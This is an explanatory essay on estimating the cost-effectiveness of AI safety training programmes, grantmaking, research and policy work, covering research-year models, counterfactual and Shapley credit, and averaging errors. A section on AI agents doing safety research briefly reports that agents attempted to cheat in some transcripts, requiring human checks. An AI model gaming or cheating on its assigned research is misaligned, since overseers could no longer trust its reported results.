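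Suppose a course for 200 students costs $1 million. Twenty of them go on to work in AI safety, but ten would have done so anyway, so the course adds ten researchers, or 5% of its students. Each of these ten works for 20 years on problems of average relevance and is one and a half times as productive as the average safety researcher. If a year of average research removes half a microdoom (roughly what follows from a 10% risk that falls by 5% with each doubling of research), each career removes 15 microdooms. The course then lowers the risk by 150 microdooms, or 1.5 basis points.

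Organisers can count the students. They have to estimate everything else, and hardly anyone has tried to do this systematically.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The most detailed attempt came in 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and runs courses. Its models leave out the last number in the chain and measure programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year equals 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness, done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community who is at their most productive. Adversarial robustness means making AI models withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

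Other work counts in proportion. The Center valued a professor's year at ten scientist years, and an engineer's or PhD student's at a tenth of one. It considered research on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The formula for one participant is:

research years = role × ability × sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI)

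The programme's benefit is this total minus what the same people would have produced without it.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple example. A $200,000 programme enrols ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and because of the programme, those who do will spend 58 years each on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 58 per $1 million.

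The Center then made the assumptions more realistic one step at a time. The table shows research years per $1 million after each step.

| Programme | Cost and number of students | Adding likely jobs | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, dropouts and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
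| Group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The last step shrinks the results by a factor of 20 to 70, largely because students do most of their research many years later. The Center counted research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. A third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD in about eight years, and at that rate research done then is worth a sixth as much as research done today. The university group's result shrinks least because some of its members are already PhD students.

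Programmes for professionals differ in that participants already do research, and the organisers only hope to change what they work on. For a trojan-detection prize, the Center assumed that 2% of the participants' later research would move to trojans, which raised the average relevance of their work from 5.05 to 5.15. This change is tiny, but it affects many people and starts at once. The next table compares three such programmes with paying a researcher directly. Two of the programmes took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

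| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist's single year counts as 84 because the Center assumed someone with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the relevance. With average ability, the scientist would score about 17 per $1 million, far below the university group. The social event's score implies that one evening led each guest to produce about half an extra research year, which seems like a lot. The event also can't grow much, so nobody could buy 29,000 research years this way for $1 million.

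The order depends heavily on the time discount. The Center chose 20% because research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who start early can influence everyone who follows. Others think the most useful safety work can't be done until models are more advanced. Someone who considers next year's research 20% *more* valuable than this year's would value research eight years away about 26 times as highly as the Center does. With a strong enough preference for later research, undergraduate stipends become the best programme.

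The Center's unit gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. The models cannot show that a programme does harm, because they count the least relevant research as roughly zero and never as negative. The inputs are also rough. Most came second-hand after “a short moment of thought”, and switching between two plausible views about which research is relevant could change a result a thousandfold.

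Converting the results into risk adds another guess. If the average safety researcher removes half a microdoom per calendar year and produces one quality-adjusted year in that time, the university group lowers risk at about $1.4 million per basis point. If the average researcher instead produces ten, each quality-adjusted year removes a tenth as much risk, and the cost rises to $14 million per basis point.

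### Who pays the salaries

The hypothetical course cost $1 million and removed 1.5 basis points of risk, or $0.67 million per basis point. But its ten extra researchers will also need salaries, offices and computing. If these cost $1 million per career, the total is $11 million, or $7.3 million per basis point. At $2 million per career, the total is $21 million, or $14 million per basis point.

The Center's scores of 140 and 170 aren't comparable. The $500,000 for a scientist pays for the research itself, but the university group's budget covers only the group, and someone else will have to pay its members when they become researchers.

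The right figure for a foundation depends on who later pays the salaries. If AI companies or governments pay them with money that wouldn't otherwise have gone to safety, the foundation can use $0.67 million per basis point. If the foundation will pay them itself, it should subtract the risk reduction it could have achieved by spending the $10 million elsewhere. If that other spending removes one basis point per $10 million, the course adds only half a basis point for its $1 million. If it removes one per $5 million, the salary money would have removed two basis points, and the foundation would do better without the course.

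The same risk reduction can also be credited more than once. The course, a later fellowship and the eventual employer could each claim credit for the same 150 microdooms. A funder that believed all three would think it had removed 4.5 basis points of risk instead of 1.5.

### What happened to real cohorts

MATS, one of the largest fellowships, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks. MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships and also finds about 80% still in AI safety. Clay produced that figure quickly, partly by eye, and included only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn.

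These figures show where alumni work, but an evaluator needs to know how many would be working there without the fellowship. In a 2024 alumni analysis, MATS reported that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. People this motivated might well have found another way into the field.

Surveys that ask people what influenced them have a similar weakness. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded among their top four influences, and 25% named a university group. But Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and respondents knew who was asking. The survey also left out people who attended the same events and then did something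 else.

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and advises readers to treat the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills make someone more useful in any job, while a stronger résumé may only help one good applicant get a job that another would otherwise have gotten.

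Programmes could learn much more by tracking the applicants they reject. None of 17 AI safety training programmes examined in 2026 had published a comparison of outcomes for accepted and rejected applicants, though most reject the large majority of applicants and keep their scores. MATS could use its waiting list as a comparison group. In summer 2026 it made 126 offers and put 63 other applicants on the list. If 80% of those offered places and 60% of those on the waiting list were working in AI safety 18 months later, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. A ten-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance, so smaller programmes would need to pool their data.

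One organiser objects that such a comparison covers the wrong people, because a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants. For example, Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for deception, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A study of borderline applicants can show whether a funder should pay for more places, but may not show whether the programme is worth running at all.

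Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says it aims more to help people enter the field sooner than to recruit people who would never have entered. This changes how many years of research to count in the estimate. Bringing someone in six months early adds half a year, compared with 20 years for someone who would never have entered. The gap narrows if little time is left, because with four years remaining, six months is an eighth of what that person could contribute.

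Some alumni may also do harm. Clay estimates that 4.5% work at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. If 80% do safety work, each person in that 4.5% would have to do about 18 times as much harm as the average safety worker does good to cancel the benefit. This assumes the fellowship was equally responsible for both groups' career choices, which nobody has checked.

### What one hire adds

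A person who takes a job deserves credit only for how much better they do it than the next candidate would have, plus whatever that candidate does instead. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications for 126 places in summer 2026, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Kidd put the rate for earlier cohorts at about 15% and said many rejected applicants were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

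The number of applicants keeps growing. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so there could be at least half as many fellows in a single year as there are staff. They seem unlikely to all find safety jobs.

When a few people are far more productive than the rest, hiring the right person matters more. If the best applicant would do ten units of good and the runner-up three, hiring the best adds seven. But someone who joins 100 equally promising applicants has only about a 1% chance of being the best, and even then adds only the difference between the good they would do and the good the runner-up would do.

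Employers also can't reliably tell who is best. One senior researcher rated 60 junior safety researchers and rated them again later. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If an employer is nearly guessing between two finalists, neither finalist should assume that withdrawing would give the job to someone worse.

A job can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill. Żurek reports that openings for generalists often attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the requirements. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) singles out research managers, who need management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with the research. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and a shortage of supervisors came up as a main reason organisations hire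 so few juniors.

A research manager can add more than another researcher would by supervising juniors the organisation would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a manager makes it possible to hire four juniors, each doing half as much as an average researcher. The manager then adds the equivalent of two average researchers, minus whatever the juniors would have achieved elsewhere. Hiring a fifth junior with nobody to supervise them may add nothing.

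### The grantmaker shortage

The largest claims about the impact of a single hire concern grantmakers. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It also said that when a strong candidate declines, it often hires nobody, and the money usually goes unspent for another year.

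At $100 million per basis point of risk reduction, $30 million of grants removes 30 microdooms. But if the money would otherwise have gone out a year later, the grantmaker deserves credit only for avoiding the delay. If waiting a year reduces the money's value by a fifth, that credit is six microdooms. This is still a lot for one person to achieve in a year, though the grantees, who do the work, could claim the same six.

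The $30 million also looks like an average. Bergal says her team of 11 makes up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff, which implies about 33 people. Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion in 2026, or about $30 million per person. The next hire might move less if colleagues are already handling the best proposals.

A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that a shortage of staff could keep so much money idle. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Fund's temporary evaluators distribute millions after a month or two of work. If that method is good enough, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if not, the Fund may be doing harm. Another complaint was that organisations appeal for people and then reject thousands of capable applicants.

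Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving replied that good organisations can have funding gaps because they want to depend less on one funder, are waiting for a review, or could use more money well but not well enough to clear the funding bar. He also said that most of the new staff time, at least on his team, would go to working out which projects are missing and finding people to found them, which takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications.

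The reply makes the job sound useful, but it weakens the claim about $30 million. Hiring another grantmaker doesn't free up money that is unspent because proposals fall below the funding bar. Someone who spends a year finding the founder of one important new organisation might direct $5 million and do more good than a colleague who renews $50 million of existing grants. An evaluator should therefore estimate which projects wouldn't exist without the new hire.

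Muehlhauser said that generalist roles often suit recent graduates and named four colleagues who had started in such roles. Another commenter noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said that Coefficient Giving can take on only so many juniors before it needs more managers. MATS found the same limit in research organisations.

### Training pays late

Bergal's main argument for field-building is that it lets people multiply their impact. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life nearly doubles what their own career achieves. She thinks many of the people now joining large safety organisations would do more good by starting or helping to build field-building organisations.

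The multiplier from recruiting depends on how much time is left. Suppose a researcher spends a year recruiting and brings in three extra people, who start when that year ends and each do half as much research per year as the recruiter. If ten years remain in which human research is useful, the recruits produce the equivalent of 13.5 years of the recruiter's work. If two years remain, they produce 1.5 years' worth. If less than 20 months remain, the recruiter would have produced more by staying in research.

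Bergal replies that new people often become useful in less than a year, including some university students, so most field-building makes sense even if time is very short. She thinks the problem is more serious for programmes aimed at high school students. The Atlas Fellowship already came last in the Center's student models, and a fixed deadline would hurt it further because research that would happen after the deadline is worth nothing.

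Funders also have to decide when to spend. In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled how quickly they should spend, given that savings earn interest but research and influence take time to build up. They tentatively recommended spending at least 5% of the available capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The field was then spending at most 3%. Funders have since sped up a great deal, and the shortage of people to fund now matters more to this decision.

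### When AI agents do the research

Training also loses value if AI systems take over the work the trainees would have done. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, AI agents outdid 28 researchers at reducing failures such as deception. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. A team of five agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, which cost about $130, while one researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

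The $4 doesn't include the computing used to train the models under study. Anthropic included it in an April 2026 experiment and got $22 an hour, still about a seventh of the researchers' pay.

The contest was also uneven because the agents, unlike the researchers, could test and revise their methods. The winning agent method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so one researcher's idea must have been far better than average.

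The agents also had some success on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic didn't test whether such improvements last through extensive further training. It also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts, so a person or another system has to check the work.

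The effect of AI agents on the value of a human researcher depends on whether they replace the researcher or help them. Suppose people have done 15,000 years of safety research and agents add the equivalent of another 135,000. If each doubling of research still removes the same share of the risk, one more year of the same kind of work removes a tenth as much as before. But if agents run the experiments, and these make up four-fifths of a project, a researcher who does the remaining fifth can finish five times as many projects, so each year of their time could be worth up to five times as much.

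Agents are most likely to replace people on problems that a benchmark already measures. Somebody still has to decide what to measure, and AI models are worse than experts at choosing between research proposals.

The employers MATS interviewed expect the effect to depend on experience. They said senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and have to rewrite it later. Within two to five years, the employers expect to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can choose good problems and direct AI systems. One of Bergal's readers guessed that half of those who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI at research. Others replied that the field also needs people to explain the danger and influence policy, where falling behind AI at research matters less.

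The Center's 2023 unit is a year of work on adversarial robustness, the kind of work most exposed to automation because it has plenty of benchmarks. At $22 an hour, an agent would cost $44,000 for the year's 2,000 hours, while the Center allowed $500,000 for a scientist. A funder using the Center's models today should give much less credit for training students to do such work, and more for training people who can supervise others or study problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

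## Why field-building, research and policy are hard to put on one scale

A funder who ranks research grants, political campaigns and training programmes by cost per basis point of risk reduction could get the order wrong even if each estimate is sound by itself. The value of a research grant depends on how much political work other people do, and vice versa.

### Solutions that nobody adopts

Suppose humanity avoids an AI catastrophe only if researchers find a technical solution and AI developers adopt it. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of a solution and a 10% chance that developers would adopt it, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 5%. A research grant that raises the 50% to 51% adds 0.1 percentage points to the 5%. A campaign that raises the 10% to 11% adds 0.5 points, so it is the better buy unless it costs more than five times as much as the grant.

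Suppose research has a 50% chance of finding a solution, and a solution has a 10% chance of being adopted, so the chance of success is 5%. Raising the chance of a solution by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the chance of success, while raising the chance of adoption by one point adds 0.5. If the chance of adoption later rises to 80%, the same research gain adds 0.8 points and the same adoption gain still adds 0.5, so the ranking reverses although neither project has changed. The separate estimates also don't add up. From the original starting point, raising the chance of a solution to 60% adds one point and raising the chance of adoption to 20% adds five, but doing both adds seven.

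Dickens argues for advocacy partly because of this dependence. He thinks too few people turn safety ideas into clauses a legislature could pass.

But the multiplication assumes that research and adoption are both indispensable. A cheap, convenient solution might spread without any law, and a lasting worldwide halt could prevent a catastrophe without a solution. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, allow for this with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

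preparedness = (γ × *R*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*R* is the stock of safety research and *I* is influence over AI developers, which includes laws and personal contacts. The weight γ reflects the importance of research, and ρ reflects how easily research and influence can replace each other. Suppose research and influence have equal weight and the field has four units of research for every unit of influence. If they are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), one more unit of influence helps as much as one more unit of research. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a product, as in the example above, and one more unit of influence helps four times as much as one more unit of research. At ρ = −1, it helps 16 times as much.

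With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs, the best plan divides spending about equally between research and influence. If the two are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, because their inputs make it cheaper. If they are very poor substitutes, funders should quickly buy influence, because they already have more research. Nobody has measured ρ, which represents how well one substitutes for the other, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of his inputs.

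### More credit than there is risk reduction

In the first example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 5% to zero without any research, so one evaluator could credit research with all five percentage points. Another could credit political work with the same five. If neither research nor political work could happen without field-building, a third could credit field-building with those five as well, and the credits would total 15 points.

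Each of these counterfactual estimates is correct, but adding them up is a mistake. Suppose funders spent $1 billion on each of the three kinds of work. Each evaluator would divide that by the same five percentage points (500 basis points) and report a cost of $2 million per basis point. But the funders spent $3 billion in total on those 500 basis points, or $6 million per basis point.

Counterfactual credits can also add up to less than the total value produced. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who independently invented calculus. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. Two safety teams that independently found the same solution would also each get zero credit.

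The Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. If only research and political work are needed, whichever comes second adds all five points. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 2.5 points. If field-building is also necessary, each of the three comes last in a third of the orders and gets 1.67 points. Sempere explains that this is the only rule with a few attractive properties, including that the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and anyone who never adds anything gets zero.

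Shapley values also seem to divide credit for hiring more fairly than counterfactual values do. Suppose an organisation has one job that produces 100 units of good, and three equally able applicants who would otherwise do nothing useful. The organisation's counterfactual effect is 100 and each applicant's is zero. Their Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and 8.33 for each applicant.

But the shares depend on how the evaluator counts contributors. If one group drafts laws and another lobbies for them, and both are necessary, the evaluator could count political work as two contributors. Research's share then falls from 2.5 to 1.67, even though the research is the same. Sempere found the same problem in an invented example about an Indian state that vaccinates people and a charity that sends them reminders. The charity pays $0.40 per vaccination if the government counts as one contributor,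 and $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies.

### Sharing credit and choosing what to fund

Sempere thinks people should use Shapley values to make decisions as well as to share credit. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units. If each takes credit for all 15 units, both will choose the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units, so both choose the separate projects.

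In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued against choosing what to do by one's share of the total benefit. In one case, four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could save 50 lives alone elsewhere. An equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so a person who counts shares will leave, and 50 more people will die. Philosophy Now retells another case, in which a fifth person is ready to fill any gap in the team. Joining then adds nothing, and it's better to save ten people elsewhere, but someone who counts an equal share of 20 lives will join anyway. A donor who funds research that a company would have paid for makes the same mistake.

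*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* disagrees with Parfit's side and calls the Shapley value “indisputably correct” for people who cooperate. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) replies that Alice and Bob have only reasoned badly about the counterfactual. If Bob would fund his own project when Alice funds hers, Alice should compare 20 units with 15 and choose the separate projects. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice adds 15 units by joining and 10 by going elsewhere, so she should join, although she wouldn't if she went by her Shapley value.

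A funder deciding on the next grant should probably ask what will happen with and without it, including how other funders will respond. Money already spent on research is no reason to halve the value of a campaign to get the results adopted. But if the funder still has to pay for the research, it should treat the two as one project and add their costs, as with the salaries of people it trains.

In his later essay on thresholds, NunoSempere says it's impossible to calculate Shapley values for existential risk, but suggests approximating them by lowering a project's estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the project needs. This would help a group of donors divide credit for past work. But if donors used it to choose new grants, they could reject a good law because it needs four partners, even if all the others have already agreed.

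### A mean of $94 billion and a mean of $7.4 million

A funder who has accounted for dependence and credit can still rank projects in the wrong order by averaging the wrong ratio. In NunoSempere's simulation of technical research, the mean cost is about $94 billion per basis point, but the mean effect is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, which converts to $7.4 million per basis point. Both figures are arithmetically correct, yet they differ by a factor of nearly 13,000.

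For a simpler example, suppose a $1 million grant is equally likely to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 basis point or by 0.001 basis points. The cost per basis point is either $1 million or $1 billion, which averages about $500 million. But the grant removes about half a basis point on average, so a funder who made a hundred such grants with independent results would expect to pay about $2 million per basis point. The mean cost is much higher because dividing $1 million by the tiny effect gives $1 billion, which dominates the average.

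Arad (2023) explains in *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* that when a positive quantity is uncertain, the mean of its reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of its mean. If a project's effect follows a log-normal distribution, the mean cost per unit of effect is too high by a factor of *e* to the power σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the effect's natural logarithm. The factor is 2.7 when σ is 1, 55 when it is 2, and about 8,100 when it is 3.

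In NunoSempere's simulation, the standard deviation of the cost is about 750 times the mean of $94 billion. This suggests that most of the mean came from a handful of simulated cases in which the field had achieved almost nothing. Running the simulation again could give a very different mean.

A funder with a fixed sum who wants to maximise expected value needs the expected fall in risk per dollar, so the $7.4 million is the relevant figure. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* makes the same point with a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. Averaging the cost per life across the three outcomes gives about $3,400, but the project saves 100 lives on average, which works out to $100 per life. In medicine, *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) concluded that analysts should divide the mean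 cost by the mean effect, because averaging the ratios can lead to inefficient choices.

When the cost is uncertain too, the right calculation depends on whether the funder has committed to a fixed budget or a fixed result. Suppose one charity sells bed nets for $1 each, and another will charge either $0.50 or $1.50, with equal probability. A donor with $100 to spend gets 100 nets from the first and an average of 133 from the second. But a donor who promises to buy 100 nets whatever they cost expects to pay $100 at either charity. Likewise, a funder who promises to support a campaign until a law passes should divide the expected fall in risk by the expected total cost.

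Whether research or politics ranks higher can depend on which average is used. By Neyman's April 2026 figures, the Bores campaign costs about $17.5 million per basis point of risk reduced. Technical research looks worse than that at NunoSempere's median of $27 million, but better at the other average, $7.4 million. Neither comparison is very reliable, because Neyman multiplied single best guesses that he may not have intended as means, and NunoSempere's research figure is an average for the whole field rather than an estimate for the next grant.

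Cost per basis point of reduction in risk doesn't work as a measure if a project might do nothing, as any AI safety project might, because the mean cost is then infinite or undefined. It also misranks harmful projects. A $1 million project that raises risk by a tenth of a basis point has a cost of minus $10 million per basis point, so a spreadsheet sorted from lowest cost to highest would put it at the top.

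Health economists often use net benefit instead, as *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains. For AI safety, it would be:

net benefit = price the funder will pay per basis point × expected fall in risk − cost

If lowering the probability of catastrophe by one basis point is worth $100 million, the harmful project has a net benefit of minus $11 million. A $5 million grant that removes 0.2 basis points on average has a net benefit of $15 million.

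### How far people agree on the same projects

The most uncertain part of the estimate depends on the type of work. For training programs, it is how many participants would have entered the field anyway. For policy work, it is how much a success would lower the risk. For research, it is whether the approach can work at all.

Estimates for different types of work also multiply different numbers of steps, so the same error at each step can favour one type over another. If an evaluator guesses 50% too high at every step, a two-step estimate for a campaign comes out 2.25 times too high, and a six-step estimate for training comes out 11.4 times too high. This overstates the value of training relative to the campaign by a factor of about five, which is more than the gap between many of the projects a funder has to rank.

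In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare the value of 15 works, two at a time. The works ranged from an online comment to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Each researcher spent only an hour or two on the task. They mostly agreed on the order but not on the size of the differences. One researcher judged the most valuable work to be about 100,000 times as valuable as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while another put the ratio at about four trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude).

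Researchers also contradicted themselves. One rated a work 33 times as valuable as another, but multiplying his comparisons through two intermediate works gave 400 times. Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a unit of research value, but after seeing the results, he wanted better ways to collect and combine the estimates first.

A second experiment is closer to a funder's problem because it mixed types of work. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six people to value nine grants, including grants for research at Berkeley, student fellowships, a seminar series on AI policy and research on the global politics of AI at Oxford. Participants first compared pairs of grants, then compared each grant with a reference grant of its type. A participant's 90% ranges from the two methods often didn't overlap for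 the same grant.

After an hour's discussion, the participants' ranges mostly overlapped, but wide ranges overlap easily. On a scale where all nine grants together are worth about 100, one participant's range for the Oxford grant was 48 to 90, another's was −16 to 54, and a third's was 0.1 to 1,000. The participants had also heard each other's views by then, and Sempere considers their convergence only a weak sign of accuracy. He suggests having a separate group value the same grants.

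The largest survey asked about kinds of work rather than actual grants. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports 50 people's answers, measured in extra technical researchers from a programme like MATS. The median respondent valued one such researcher as much as giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker. The median value of an AI journalist was 1.2 researchers, and that of a typical policy worker was about 0.7. Improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth 65 researchers, or $8.1 million.

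One reader thought this valued public policy far too low, since the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another thought the survey's five-point improvement was too poorly defined to value. Neyman put the difference between wise and unwise government at five percentage points of risk. If the survey's improvement is a twentieth of that difference, it removes 25 basis points, and the respondents valued it at only about $320,000 per basis point. Either they thought policy mattered much less than Neyman did, or they thought spending elsewhere could reduce risk very cheaply.

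Respondents with policy experience gave much the same answers as those with technical experience. But one reader who analysed the data found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and the same was true within outreach and within technical work. This makes it less likely that people answered at random. It also means that how a funder divides money between types of work may depend on which evaluators it picks, even if the evaluators agree about the best project of each type.

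### Ranges and shared inputs

The most common remedy is to replace single numbers with ranges, which Sempere tried in his estimate for GovAI, the group behind the Oxford grant. He guessed a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that such AI would come from Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it if it did. He also guessed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good result in that case from 50% to 55%. He reported that GovAI lowered the risk by 8.1 basis points, and that using ranges raised this estimate to 52.

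Sempere's inputs don't produce the results he reports. His single numbers multiply to 16 basis points rather than 8.1, which includes an extra factor of one-half. His ranges give an average of about five basis points, so his 52 seems to have a misplaced decimal point. Most of the drop from 16 to five happened because he changed his mind about GovAI's effect, replacing five percentage points with a range of 0.1 to 10, which has a mean of about 2.6.

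If inputs are independent and each single number is the mean of its range, replacing the numbers with ranges doesn't change the expected result. But people usually guess the middle of a range, and the mean is higher if the range has a long upper tail. Multiplying the middle values of Sempere's ranges gives 1.1 basis points, about a fifth of the average.

Ranges don't help if two models contradict each other. The earlier research estimate, for the invented honesty project, used a 50% chance that developers would adopt its solution. If the funder's political estimate uses a 10% chance, the research will look five times as good as it should by comparison. All the models should use the same figures for the level of risk, the time left and the chance of adoption. An error in the level of risk will then change the estimates for all projects against that risk by the same proportion, so it won't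 change their order.

### Dividing the budget

A funder can avoid many of the hardest comparisons by ranking research against research and campaigns against campaigns, and only then dividing the budget between types. Unknowns that affect every project of one type mostly cancel when those projects are compared with each other, and Sempere's researchers agreed much more on rankings than on the size of the values. He suggests sorting grants into groups, ranking the grants within each group, and comparing the best ones across groups. His experiment took about three to five hours of work per grant. At that rate, he thought, the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could value all 300 to 1,000 grants that effective altruists made each year. For important decisions, he would still rather estimate each step by which a project might help, because other people can check the steps.

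Dividing money between types of work still requires an exchange rate, but perhaps not a precise one. Suppose preparedness is the square root of the product of research and influence, and a unit of each costs the same. An equal split of the money is then best. Compared with that, a 70 to 30 split loses only 8% of the preparedness, a 90 to 10 split loses 40%, and spending everything on one loses all of it. A funder who can't tell whether the right split is 60 to 40 or 40 to 60 therefore loses little by splitting the money equally.

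Diminishing returns justify splitting money between research and policy, but uncertainty alone doesn't. If returns didn't diminish and research and policy worked independently, a funder who maximised expected value should put everything into whichever had the higher expected return, even if it was almost as likely to turn out worse as better. Returns diminish with everyone's spending, not only this funder's. NunoSempere notes that if another billionaire funded all the plausible technical research, his benchmark based on that research would no longer work.

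Suppose the field spends $100 million a year on research and $10 million on policy, returns to both are logarithmic, and doubling policy spending would do half as much good as doubling research spending. The next dollar would then do five times as much good in policy as in research, and policy would remain the better use of an extra dollar until spending on it reached $50 million. A donor with $1 million should give all of it to policy. A funder with $100 million should give the first $40 million to policy, then $40 million to research and another $20 million to policy.
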